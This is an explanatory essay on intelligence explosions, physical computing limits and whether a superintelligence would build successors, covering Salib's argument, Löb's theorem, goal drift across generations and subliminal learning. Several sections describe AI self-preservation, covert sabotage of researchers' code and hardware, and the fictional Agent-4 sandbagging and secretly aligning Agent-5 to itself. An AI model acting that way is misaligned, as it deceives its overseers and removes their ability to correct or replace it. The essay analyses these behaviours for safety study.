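Suppose that an approach to AI starts at a capability of 1, doubles every three months at first and has a ceiling of 1,000. Three years later, somebody starts work on a new approach. It begins at 10, far behind what the old one can do by then, and it doubles only every six months, but its ceiling is 1,000,000. If both follow the equation above, this is what happens:

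| Year | Old approach | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 16 | – |
| 2 | 204 | – |
| 3 | 804 | 10 |
| 5 | 999 | 160 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 640 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 141,000 |
| 14 | 1,000 | 977,000 |

Between year 4 and about year 6.3, the best available machine hardly improves. Someone who looked only at that machine in year 5 would reasonably conclude that the explosion was over. The machine that eventually overtakes it already exists by then, but is less than a fifth as capable, so nobody has much reason to use it. The second climb is slower than the first, with capability growing at most fourfold a year instead of sixteenfold, but it reaches a level a thousand times higher.

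The example leaves out the important possibility that the stalled machine could work on the new approach itself. If it is already far better than people at research, the plateau between the two climbs might be short or not visible at all. A long plateau is more likely if the next approach needs something that thinking can't supply quickly, such as new factories or years of experiments, or if the machine is bad at thinking of alternatives.

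A rival can overtake the leader without a new approach. Suppose it uses the same approach as the leader and starts six months late, but has enough extra resources to raise its capability ceiling from 1,000 to 2,000. Early on, it is about a quarter as capable as the leader. It passes the leader soon after year 3, because the leader has slowed down near its ceiling and the rival hasn't. If their ceilings were equal, the rival would never pass the leader, but the gap would be less than 1% by year 5. A head start matters most midway through the growth, when the leader would also have the best chance of preventing others from catching up.

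### Why later waves could be slower

Forethought's three feedback loops are possible sources of a second wave. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far each loop could increase effective compute, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Effective compute is computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

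| Loop | Slow step | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Fitting out factories and printing a stock of new chips, many months | About 6 |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | About 5 on Earth, 9 more with all of the Sun's energy |

The figure for software comes from a comparison with people. Forethought assumes that training the first AI as capable as a top human takes 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. If the operations are equally useful, software would have to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person. Forethought then adds between four and ten more, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to build brains under biological constraints. The total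 is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

This estimate is very rough, and Forethought calls its whole document a rough research note. Nobody can convert brain activity into arithmetic operations with much confidence, and the allowance for doing better than a brain is a guess. The estimate for chip production is much firmer, because physicists know how much energy the Sun gives off. In early 2025, AI chips used about 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000.

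On Earth, the two chip loops together have slightly less room to grow than software, about 11 orders of magnitude against 12, so a later wave would be larger than the software explosion only if that explosion stopped early. With all of the Sun's energy, the chip loops would have about 20, and a later wave could be larger even if software had already reached its limit. Forethought describes a "bumpy scenario" in which software improves rapidly for about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Explosions that also involve chips begin later and more gradually, but eventually become extremely fast. If the estimates are right, about 20 of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth would still remain when the software explosion faded. Better chips would also restart the software loop, since human or AI programmers could design algorithms to suit them.

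The speed of a wave of chip production depends on how quickly factories can multiply. Growing by five orders of magnitude takes about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years at one doubling a year and less than a year and a half at one a month. Forethought thinks doubling in days may be physically possible, since fruit flies and their brains can multiply at about that rate. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so a general-purpose chip may take longer to make.

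*The Industrial Explosion* expects physical expansion to begin with AI directing people in manual work, and to continue with robots once human labour reaches its limits. The early stage would therefore move at a pace people and regulators can manage. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* finds it quite plausible that automated research would make AI far better very quickly, but questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is the main constraint on physical technology. If it isn't, a superintelligence could spend years waiting for equipment before the next wave began.

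The order of the loops also affects who might overtake the leader. According to Forethought, a software explosion would favour whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms, probably an American company. A full industrial explosion would also depend on mining, construction and energy, and would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states. A country that lost the software race could therefore still win a later one, unless the early leader's advantage had already become too great to overcome.

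### How far away the physical limits are

Chips are still a long way from the limits that physics imposes. One limit comes from a principle that Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, nothing in the output records which of the three other combinations went in.

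Forethought assumes about ten erasures for each arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers, which puts the limit at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement.

Present chip technology would reach its limit much sooner. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that it could become only about 200 times more efficient than it was then. A transistor needs far more than the minimum energy to store a bit reliably, and a chip also has to charge the wires that carry its signals. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, some 200 million times Landauer's minimum. So the hardware ceiling in Ord's list is probably about 10,000 times lower than the physical one, and only a new kind of chip could close the gap.

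Reversible computing could get below Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because a reversible computer never discards information. Its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. Any computation can in principle run this way, but a real machine makes errors and has to erase some bits to correct them.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), calculated a limit that applies even to reversible computers. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and that time gets shorter as the system's energy rises. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

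2E ÷ πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that uses its entire mass as energy, according to E = mc². It could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and if it filled one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits.

Nobody is likely to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the true limit at least a thousand times lower. A more useful comparison is Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, which is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

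Nvidia's H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Each operation consists of several thousand simpler logical steps, so the fair figure to compare with Lloyd's limits is about 5 × 10¹⁸ steps per second. That is still about 21 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below his limit for ordinary matter and 32 below his ultimate limit.

These numbers make it unlikely that the first explosion would stop at the limits of physics. It would be much more likely to stop because it ran out of data, ideas, chips or electricity, and somebody else could later find more of those. The numbers don't show how intelligent a machine could become, because nobody knows how much intelligence extra computing power would add at that scale.

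### History as a series of growth modes

Robin Hanson has argued that the world economy has already gone through something like a series of explosions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modelled two million years of world output as a hunting economy, a farming economy and an industrial one, each growing at its own steady rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The model gives a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, but the economy was actually doubling about every 15 years at the time. Hanson attributed the difference to the slow transition to industry, which he said was still going on.

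On this view, growth speeds up in jumps, and each jump makes it more than a hundred times faster. A new mode of growth may be impossible until the previous one has produced a large enough economy or the necessary technology. That would be one reason to expect a second explosion to start only after the first had met those conditions. For example, a superintelligence running on today's chips might have to build a much larger industry before the next approach became practical.

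Hanson then estimated that if the economy jumped again, by as much as it did in one of the previous three jumps (counting the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies), output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He noted that this was a remarkably precise estimate, and it is much too precise for the evidence. His alternative model, which adds the growth curves together, gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years.

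The model fits past data well, with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single curve that rises to infinity in 2004. But a model with several curves has more numbers to adjust, so we should expect it to fit better. The model also uses only 54 data points, and the oldest are rough guesses about prehistoric populations. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* doubts whether sophisticated mathematics adds much to informal argument when the data are this bad. Since Hanson wrote, the world economy has not moved noticeably closer to doubling every six years.

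In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applied the same pattern to a society of emulated human minds, or ems. Its economy would double in less than a month, and the era would last only "a year or two". The era could be this short because each earlier mode multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes eight or nine doublings. Many ems would run about a thousand times faster than people, so two years would feel to them like about two thousand.

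Hanson says little about what would follow the em era. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that something else might follow, "I know not what". In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he pointed out that new ways to calculate and communicate appeared about halfway through each past era, such as mathematics and writing in the farming era, and that the next era depended on them. Ems might similarly invent a language for sharing brain states, or better markets for combining their beliefs. He called this crude speculation from three data points.

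*The Age of Em* also assumes that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. By late 2026 that looked unlikely, since machine learning had advanced a long way and nobody had emulated a human brain. But the idea that an era can be short in calendar time applies to any society of minds that think and build much faster than people do, whether or not they are emulations.

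### Would every explosion end at the same level?

Some fiction writers have imagined many levels of superintelligence. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), a supercomputer that the American military built for war loses interest in it and lectures people on philosophy instead. Golem describes levels of intelligence separated by dangerous gaps, which a mind has to cross without knowing what is on the other side. A more advanced machine, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people, and Golem eventually falls silent too. Orion's Arm, a science-fiction world that many authors have built online since 2000, has six levels above the human one, and the minds on each level can't understand those on the next. These stories illustrate how a superintelligence could be as far below its successor as people are below it. They aren't evidence that such levels exist, because authors can put barriers wherever they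 suit the plot.

Intelligence explosions would end at the same level if they all reached the limits of intelligence, or if they reached physical limits with equal resources. Neither seems likely for the first few explosions. Two projects with different data, chips and starting models would probably stall at different levels, and the one that stalled lower could be overtaken.

The differences might shrink with time as ideas spread. A project that stalled because of poor algorithms could copy or steal better ones, and a superintelligence might be able to work out how a rival succeeded just from knowing that it had. Chips, energy and land can't be copied this way, so explosions that ended with the same algorithms could still end with very unequal amounts of computing power.

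How much this inequality would matter depends on the task. Judging by how chess ratings rise with computing power, a machine with a thousand times the resources would have a large but limited advantage at chess. On a problem that a smaller machine can already solve perfectly, the extra resources would add nothing. If two explosions stalled for lack of different kinds of data, one machine might be better at designing chips and the other at negotiating, and it might be impossible to say which had overtaken the other.

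## Would a superintelligence build a successor that surpasses it?

A superintelligence that could design something more capable than itself would have to decide, as its own makers did, whether to build a machine that could achieve far more but might not pursue what its designer wanted. Good inferred an intelligence explosion from the ability to build a better machine, without addressing this choice. But Chalmers listed unwillingness to build a successor among the things that could prevent an explosion.

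Writers on this question often say that a machine "wants" or "fears" something. They usually mean only that it acts as if it had certain goals, whether or not it feels anything.

### Why most goals favour greater ability

The best-known case for building such a successor comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to self-improve. In a 2008 conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot. If the robot finds a more efficient algorithm, it will play better in every later game, so one good change can be worth more than any number of single wins. The same is true of a machine that proves theorems or runs a factory.

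A change to the robot's goals would last just as long. Omohundro imagines a book-loving machine that acquires the goal of burning books and then works against everything it used to value. He therefore expects a machine to study itself closely and state its goals explicitly before changing itself. But he still expects it to modify itself, and he considers attempts to stop it hopeless. For example, if its designers gave it an aversion to editing its own code, it could build other agents to do the editing.

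*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that greater intelligence helps with most goals but also takes time, effort and storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom expects an agent to value self-improvement very highly in one special case, where its goals are fairly open-ended and it could become the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the future as it prefers. An agent that already has that power has less to gain from improving itself further.

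### When a rational agent keeps its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect machines to protect their final goals, because a future self with different goals would not serve the present ones. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter studied agents that can rewrite their own utility function, the rule that scores how desirable each outcome is. They found that whether such an agent protects its goals depends on how it judges the future.

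Suppose a chess agent expects to win 60 of its next 100 games. It could edit its utility function so that every game counts as a win, but it would then stop trying and win only 10.

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Score without the edit | Score with the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 60 | 100 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | By its present function, but without seeing that the edit will change how it plays | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
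| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for how it will play afterwards | 60 | 10 | Refuses |

Everitt and his colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly, and that neither the outside world nor the agent's utility function responds to the edit itself. Most of the known exceptions break one of these assumptions. Omohundro describes a machine that gives itself a desire for revenge and lets its enemies see the change, which deters them from attacking. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals because others have preferences about them, or drop part of its utility function because storing it takes too many resources.

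A realistic agent would judge a successor as it would judge an edit to itself, by how well the result would serve its present goals. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a trained neural network will reason this way. A careless designer could instead produce a hedonistic agent, which would not object to a successor with different goals if it counted the successor as itself.

### Salib's case against self-improvement

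If an agent does care about its present goals, building a successor looks dangerous. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a superintelligence are also reasons for an AI to fear its own successor. He takes as given that a capable machine can have almost any goal, that almost any goal makes power useful, and that alignment is hard, and none of these reasons depends on the designer being human.

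Salib explains why an AI may have no advantage over people in aligning a successor, even though programmers wrote down the objective it was trained on and it could copy that objective. Suppose an AI gets credit for each paper clip it makes. A successor with a copy of that objective gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, so the two compete for steel. The AI could avoid this by having both machines optimise one shared objective, but training doesn't reliably make a machine pursue the objective it was trained on.

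Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the agent to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. Similarly, a paper clip machine might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same objective might discover casting and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first machine, which values bending metal, would regard it as a disaster.

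The designer would therefore have to pass on the goals it had actually learned, which are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. Salib concludes that an AI would find it roughly as hard to align a successor as people find it to align an AI.

Whether an AI builds a successor then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI and aligning the improved AI. Salib thinks they will most likely come in that order. To recognise the danger, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have others. To improve AI deliberately, it also needs a command of machine learning beyond the state of the art. Building an aligned system should be harder still, because aligned systems are probably a small minority of capable ones. An AI with the first two abilities but not the third could build a successor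 but would decline to. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way", and that people could use the pause to solve alignment themselves.

### How sure would the machine have to be?

Salib gives the machine a reason not to build a successor, but it also has Omohundro's reason to build one. A simple calculation can weigh them. Let V be the value the machine expects to achieve, by its own standards, without a successor. Let W be the value it would achieve through a successor that shared its goals, and suppose that a successor with other goals would achieve nothing the machine cares about. If p is the probability that the goals match, building the successor is worthwhile when

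p × W > V, or p > V ÷ W

| The machine's situation | V | W | Confidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successor would do slightly better | 100 | 110 | 91% |
| A successor would do twice as well | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| The machine already achieves nearly all it could | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Somebody is about to replace the machine | 5 | 110 | 5% |

The same fear can therefore stop one machine from building a successor and hardly affect another. The table leaves out a third option, which is to wait and work on alignment until p is higher. A patient machine would usually prefer that, so Salib's argument is a better reason to expect a delay than a permanent stop.

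### Solving alignment, or avoiding the problem

Salib accepts that an AI able to align its successor could improve itself without fear, and might even be glad to be replaced. Bostrom explains that because software can copy itself or move to another machine, an AI may care little whether one particular copy survives as long as its goals do.

An AI may also have advantages that Salib doesn't give enough weight. It could experiment on thousands of copies of itself, and its goals might be much simpler than human ones. Salib argues that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too, which would make the world safer. But those experiments could make alignment easy for an AI while it stays hard for people, and the AI would need to be only slightly ahead of them.

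Salib's plateau is also at about the human level, whereas the machine here is already superintelligent. He says that if people pushed AI to superhuman levels, the AI would probably solve alignment before they did. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect a pause before the first superintelligence than to expect that no other would follow it.

A machine could also improve in ways that barely involve alignment. If it switched to a faster method of multiplying large tables of numbers, and that method always gave the same answers as the old one, it would speed up without changing its goals. It could also move to faster chips or run more copies of itself. Salib replies that new hardware would require conspicuous work in the physical world, and that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities. He adds that copies could become rivals if each cared about its own output,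 and that large groups often act in ways their members didn't intend.

These are real risks, but they seem much smaller than the risk of training a new mind. Efficiency gains alone could also drive much of an intelligence explosion, since the growth models discussed earlier describe an increase in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence.

Changes to how the machine thinks are harder to make safely, even in small steps. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of preserving the machine's goals, and the risks are independent, the goals have about a 61% chance of surviving all 50. In a shorter version of the paper for the Alignment Forum, Salib points out that the machine couldn't count on changing back, because the altered version would want to keep its new goals. The machine could leave an unaltered copy in charge of each trial, but that copy would then have to control something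 more capable than itself.

### Rivals and orders

Even a reluctant machine might build a successor if it expected a rival to build one first. Salib hopes that AIs would be better than people at avoiding such a race. They might show each other their code, or predict each other's choices because they are copies, and at first there might be only a few of them. He also suggests that the situation may resemble a stag hunt, in which holding back is best for everyone as long as each trusts the others to do the same. Salib acknowledges that a machine would learn little from reading another AI's code if nobody can read goals from weights.

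People are rivals too, since they would keep building better models and stop running the old ones. Salib thinks AIs might respond by secretly corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence, but it is not very reassuring, because people would already have lost control of any AI capable of such sabotage. An AI incapable of it would be in the last row of the table. If it refused to help, its developers could retrain it or give the work to another model, so it would lose little by building the successor and trying to pass on its own goals.

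Present models work on their successors because people ask them to. When Salib first posted his paper in May 2023, the leading models were poor at machine learning research, but he reported that GPT-4 could already explain the risk an AI would run by building a better one. Three years later, models could also do much of the research, but they hadn't solved alignment. The abilities have arrived in roughly the order he predicted, but the plateau has not occurred.

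Salib can answer that his prediction applies only if AIs have a say in the matter. He also excludes tool-like systems that lack a model of their own goals, and today's models may be closer to those than to the agents he describes. A model might also have preferences about its successor but no good opportunity to act on them. A model doing its assigned work under supervision would look much the same whether or not it had such preferences.

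### Löb's theorem and the trust problem

A cautious machine might try to prove that its successor will serve its goals. It can't do this by checking each of the successor's future actions, for the same reason that a weaker chess player can't predict Deep Blue's moves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle. The designer therefore has to approve how the successor makes decisions without knowing what it will decide.

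In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem using agents that have a goal and a set of axioms, T, and take an action only after proving from T that it leads to the goal. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents such an agent from approving a successor built in the same way, even though it seems reasonable that it should.

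Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. Löb's theorem is

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, if T proves that φ is true provided T has a proof of it, then T already proves φ. The theorem applies to any set of axioms strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic and statements about its own proofs. We naturally assume that whatever our axioms prove is true. But a consistent T can establish this only for the particular statements it can prove anyway.

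The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and we add "φ is false" as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T has no proof of φ. If T has no proof of φ, adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts T, which means T proves φ.

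Now suppose that machine A is deciding whether to build machine B, and that both use T and act only on proof.

1. A has to prove that whatever B does will lead to the goal.
2. A knows that B takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to the goal.
3. A therefore needs to get from "T proves that this action leads to the goal" to "this action leads to the goal".
4. By Löb's theorem, A can take that step only for actions that T really does prove lead to the goal. To take it for every action, including blowing up the laboratory, T would have to prove that every action leads to the goal.

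A consistent T can't prove that unless the goal is trivial. A would therefore have to check B's actions one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out.

A could avoid this problem by using stronger axioms than B. Call ordinary arithmetic T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five generations the successor uses T₀, and it can approve only machines whose axioms are weaker than ordinary arithmetic.

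These successors are weaker only in what they can prove, and could still be much faster and better at design than the machines that approved them. A builder who wanted Chalmers's 49 generations could start at T₄₉, so the ladder doesn't put a low limit on the length of an explosion. But a machine that edited itself a thousand times a day would use up a thousand rungs a day. In this model a machine couldn't even prove that it is safe to leave itself running unchanged until tomorrow, which suggests a problem with using proof as the standard of trust.

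*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes trust in oneself and one's successors as "necessary but tricky". The strongest repairs produce contradictions, and weaker ones can let a machine procrastinate forever. If the machine only has to prove that the goal will be achieved at some point, it can leave the job to its successor, which can do the same, so the job never gets done. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on the remaining open problems, researchers have found formal constructions that avoid both failures, but they still lack a satisfactory account of how a machine could trust its own reasoning as it would any other reliable process in the world.

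### Trust without proof

Fallenstein and Soares thought real machines were unlikely to act only on proof. They used proof because it was the best formal model of abstract reasoning available. A real machine could act when it was only 99% sure.

The most developed theory of this kind is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities as it computes longer. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market where no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

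This solves much of the problem. The algorithm becomes confident that no proof up to a given length, even an enormous one, will derive a contradiction from its axioms, though it never becomes certain that no proof of any length will. It also learns to trust its later beliefs. If it gives a statement a probability of 30%, then learns that after another year of computing it will give the statement at least 90%, its probability should, roughly speaking, rise to at least 90% immediately. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because being confident in a statement is different from having proved it.

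But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might take. The guarantees also cover the same algorithm running for longer, not a successor with a new design. Most importantly, they concern beliefs, and a successor could be right about everything and still want something its designer would hate. A machine that trusted its successor's judgement would therefore still have the alignment problem that Salib describes.

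### A power with no rivals

A superintelligence without significant rivals would have the least reason to risk building a successor that surpasses it. Bostrom calls a superintelligence a singleton if it has no significant rivals or opposition and can therefore decide global policy alone. He expects a singleton to develop most technologies that would help it shape the world, such as spacecraft that can copy themselves. But he also lists reasons why it might not develop a particular technology. The technology might be of no use to it or take too many resources. The singleton might also have a final goal that rules the technology out, or have made a binding promise not to develop it.

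His remaining reason applies most clearly to a successor. A singleton that wasn't sure it would stay stable might avoid anything that threatened its stability, just as a world government might avoid technologies that make rebellion easier. Few things would threaten a singleton more than a machine that could outwit it. It also wouldn't need to hurry, because there would be no arms race. If its goals extended over a billion years, spending a thousand years checking a design would take up only a millionth of that time.

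A singleton could therefore remain less capable than its technology would allow indefinitely, and it could prevent anyone else from starting a second explosion. It might not hold back forever, because greater ability would help so much with some goals that a patient singleton would eventually build a successor it trusted. It might also suspect that other superintelligences exist elsewhere in the universe, and Bostrom says nobody fully understands the strategic considerations this raises. A singleton might find it safer to build specialised tools that solve particular problems without having goals of their own.

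A stable singleton would be good for people only if its goals were good for people. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that prefers to change itself might not prefer the changes people would like.

### Agent-4 and Agent-5

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI that builds a successor and aligns it to itself. An invented American company called OpenBrain asks Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any person, to design Agent-5 and make it follow the company's written rules. Agent-4 likes succeeding at its tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats the rules as constraints to work around. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

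Agent-4 faces the difficulty that Salib identified. It has a tangle of tendencies spread across its network and isn't sure which of them count as goals. It studies its network with better tools than the human researchers have, and puts off the questions it can't answer. It designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can decide later what it wants. This is much easier than specifying all its values, because Agent-5 needs to know only whose wishes to follow.

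In tests, the researchers detect copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 also does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its network, as if it had been holding back. In one version, the people in charge keep using it because a Chinese project is close behind. Agent-4 completes Agent-5, which gains the trust of the company and the government while serving Agent-4. Agent-5 later joins its Chinese rival in designing a common successor, supposedly to enforce a peace treaty, and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the other version, people shut Agent-4 down and build models whose reasoning they can follow.

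The scenario is an illustration, and its authors chose both endings, but it shows how the replies to Salib could work together. Agent-4 solves just enough of the alignment problem, has little to lose because the company plans to replace it anyway, and appears to follow instructions. Traits can pass from one model to another by accident, but Agent-4 passes on its loyalties deliberately while doing work people assigned it. To catch this, the company's reviewers would have to distinguish an Agent-5 loyal to them from one loyal to Agent-4, and they would depend on Agent-4 for much of the evidence.

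## Would human intentions survive many generations of machines?

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a single handover is enough to replace a company's intentions with those of its AI. An intelligence explosion could involve dozens or hundreds of handovers, and small risks at each one would accumulate, as they did for the machine that changed itself in 50 steps. If each handover has the same independent chance, p, of preserving the intended goals, and lost goals never come back, the chance that the goals survive n handovers is pⁿ.

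| Chance that one handover preserves the goals | After 10 handovers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A method can fail no more than about once in 950 handovers if it is to have a 90% chance of lasting through 100. The table's figures depend heavily on the assumptions and aren't a forecast, because nobody has measured how often real handovers fail.

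Failures at different handovers may share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the method for passing on goals is unsound, and that a sound method never fails. Then a single handover has a 99% chance of succeeding, and so does a chain of 100. The success rate for single handovers is therefore not enough to predict how a long chain will turn out.

The failure rate may also change along the chain. If each machine were twice as good at alignment as the one before, the rate might go 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the goals would have a 98% chance of surviving forever. But successors may get harder to understand, which would raise the rate. The goals have some chance of surviving an endless chain only if the failure rates add up to a finite total, a condition similar to the one Ord found for generation times.

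### Repair and corruption

Lost goals might come back, because people or other machines may notice a fault and correct it. Suppose that an aligned machine has a 1% chance of producing a misaligned successor, and that a misaligned machine has a 9% chance of being followed by an aligned one. If x is the long-run share of generations that are aligned, losses and repairs balance when

0.01 × x = 0.09 × (1 − x)

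which gives x = 0.9. However long the chain gets, about 90% of its generations are aligned.

This is much better than a steady decline, but the misaligned generations come in runs averaging about eleven, and a chain has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 handovers without a misaligned generation. People might put up with misaligned machines that merely flatter their users. It would be much more serious if the machines could prevent later repairs. If each misaligned machine has a 1% chance of ending repair for good, and the other two rates stay the same, the chance that the goals are permanently lost is about 8% after 100 generations and 60% after 1,000.

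Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let "a single unaligned AI" deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. Such a machine would raise the loss rate and lower the repair rate, since it would design its successors and might also help test them. Repair could also get harder without sabotage. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Bigger jumps between models would also take away people's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do.

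Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that the rare misalignment in its current models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. That would happen if machines introduced faults faster than anyone could find and fix them.

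Repair is more likely if something outside the chain stays fixed. Developers could keep an old model that they understand well and use it to check every later one, or test every model against the same record of what people wanted. Comparing each machine only with its parent is a much weaker check. Suppose every generation shifts by one unit, which is too little for the test to detect. If the shifts all go the same way, the hundredth machine is 100 units from the original, even though no test detected a change. If each shift is equally likely to go either way, the hundredth machine is typically only about ten units away. Shifts that come from the same flaw in a training method would tend to go the same way. A fixed standard can become outdated, though, because people may change their minds about what they want.

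### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

Löb's theorem limits what a machine can prove about its successor, so evidence about inheritance has to come mainly from experiments. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output appears to have nothing to do with the trait. This is called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran many variations of the experiment, which has four steps:

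1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction about wolves, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts 100 times each.

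In one version of the experiment, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, although it had trained only on numbers. One proposed explanation is that making some of a network's outputs more likely also affects unrelated ones, so a student that copies the teacher's slightly unusual choice of digits also moves towards its choice of animal. If successors inherited dangerous traits this way, developers couldn't prevent it just by reading the training data and removing anything suspicious.

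Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. With the smallest add-on, the student mentioned wolves in only 1.2% of its answers. The figure rose to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on and fell to 10.3% with the largest. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

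The effect also depends on the standing instruction that precedes each question, such as one telling the model its name and maker. The student that reached 50.4% trained with its usual instruction, but without that instruction it mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

These results are reassuring for a successor whose developers train all of its weights, but less so for testing. In another version, the student trained under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction, but in 0.9% under the model's usual one. A tester who tried only the usual instruction would have concluded that the student rarely mentioned wolves.

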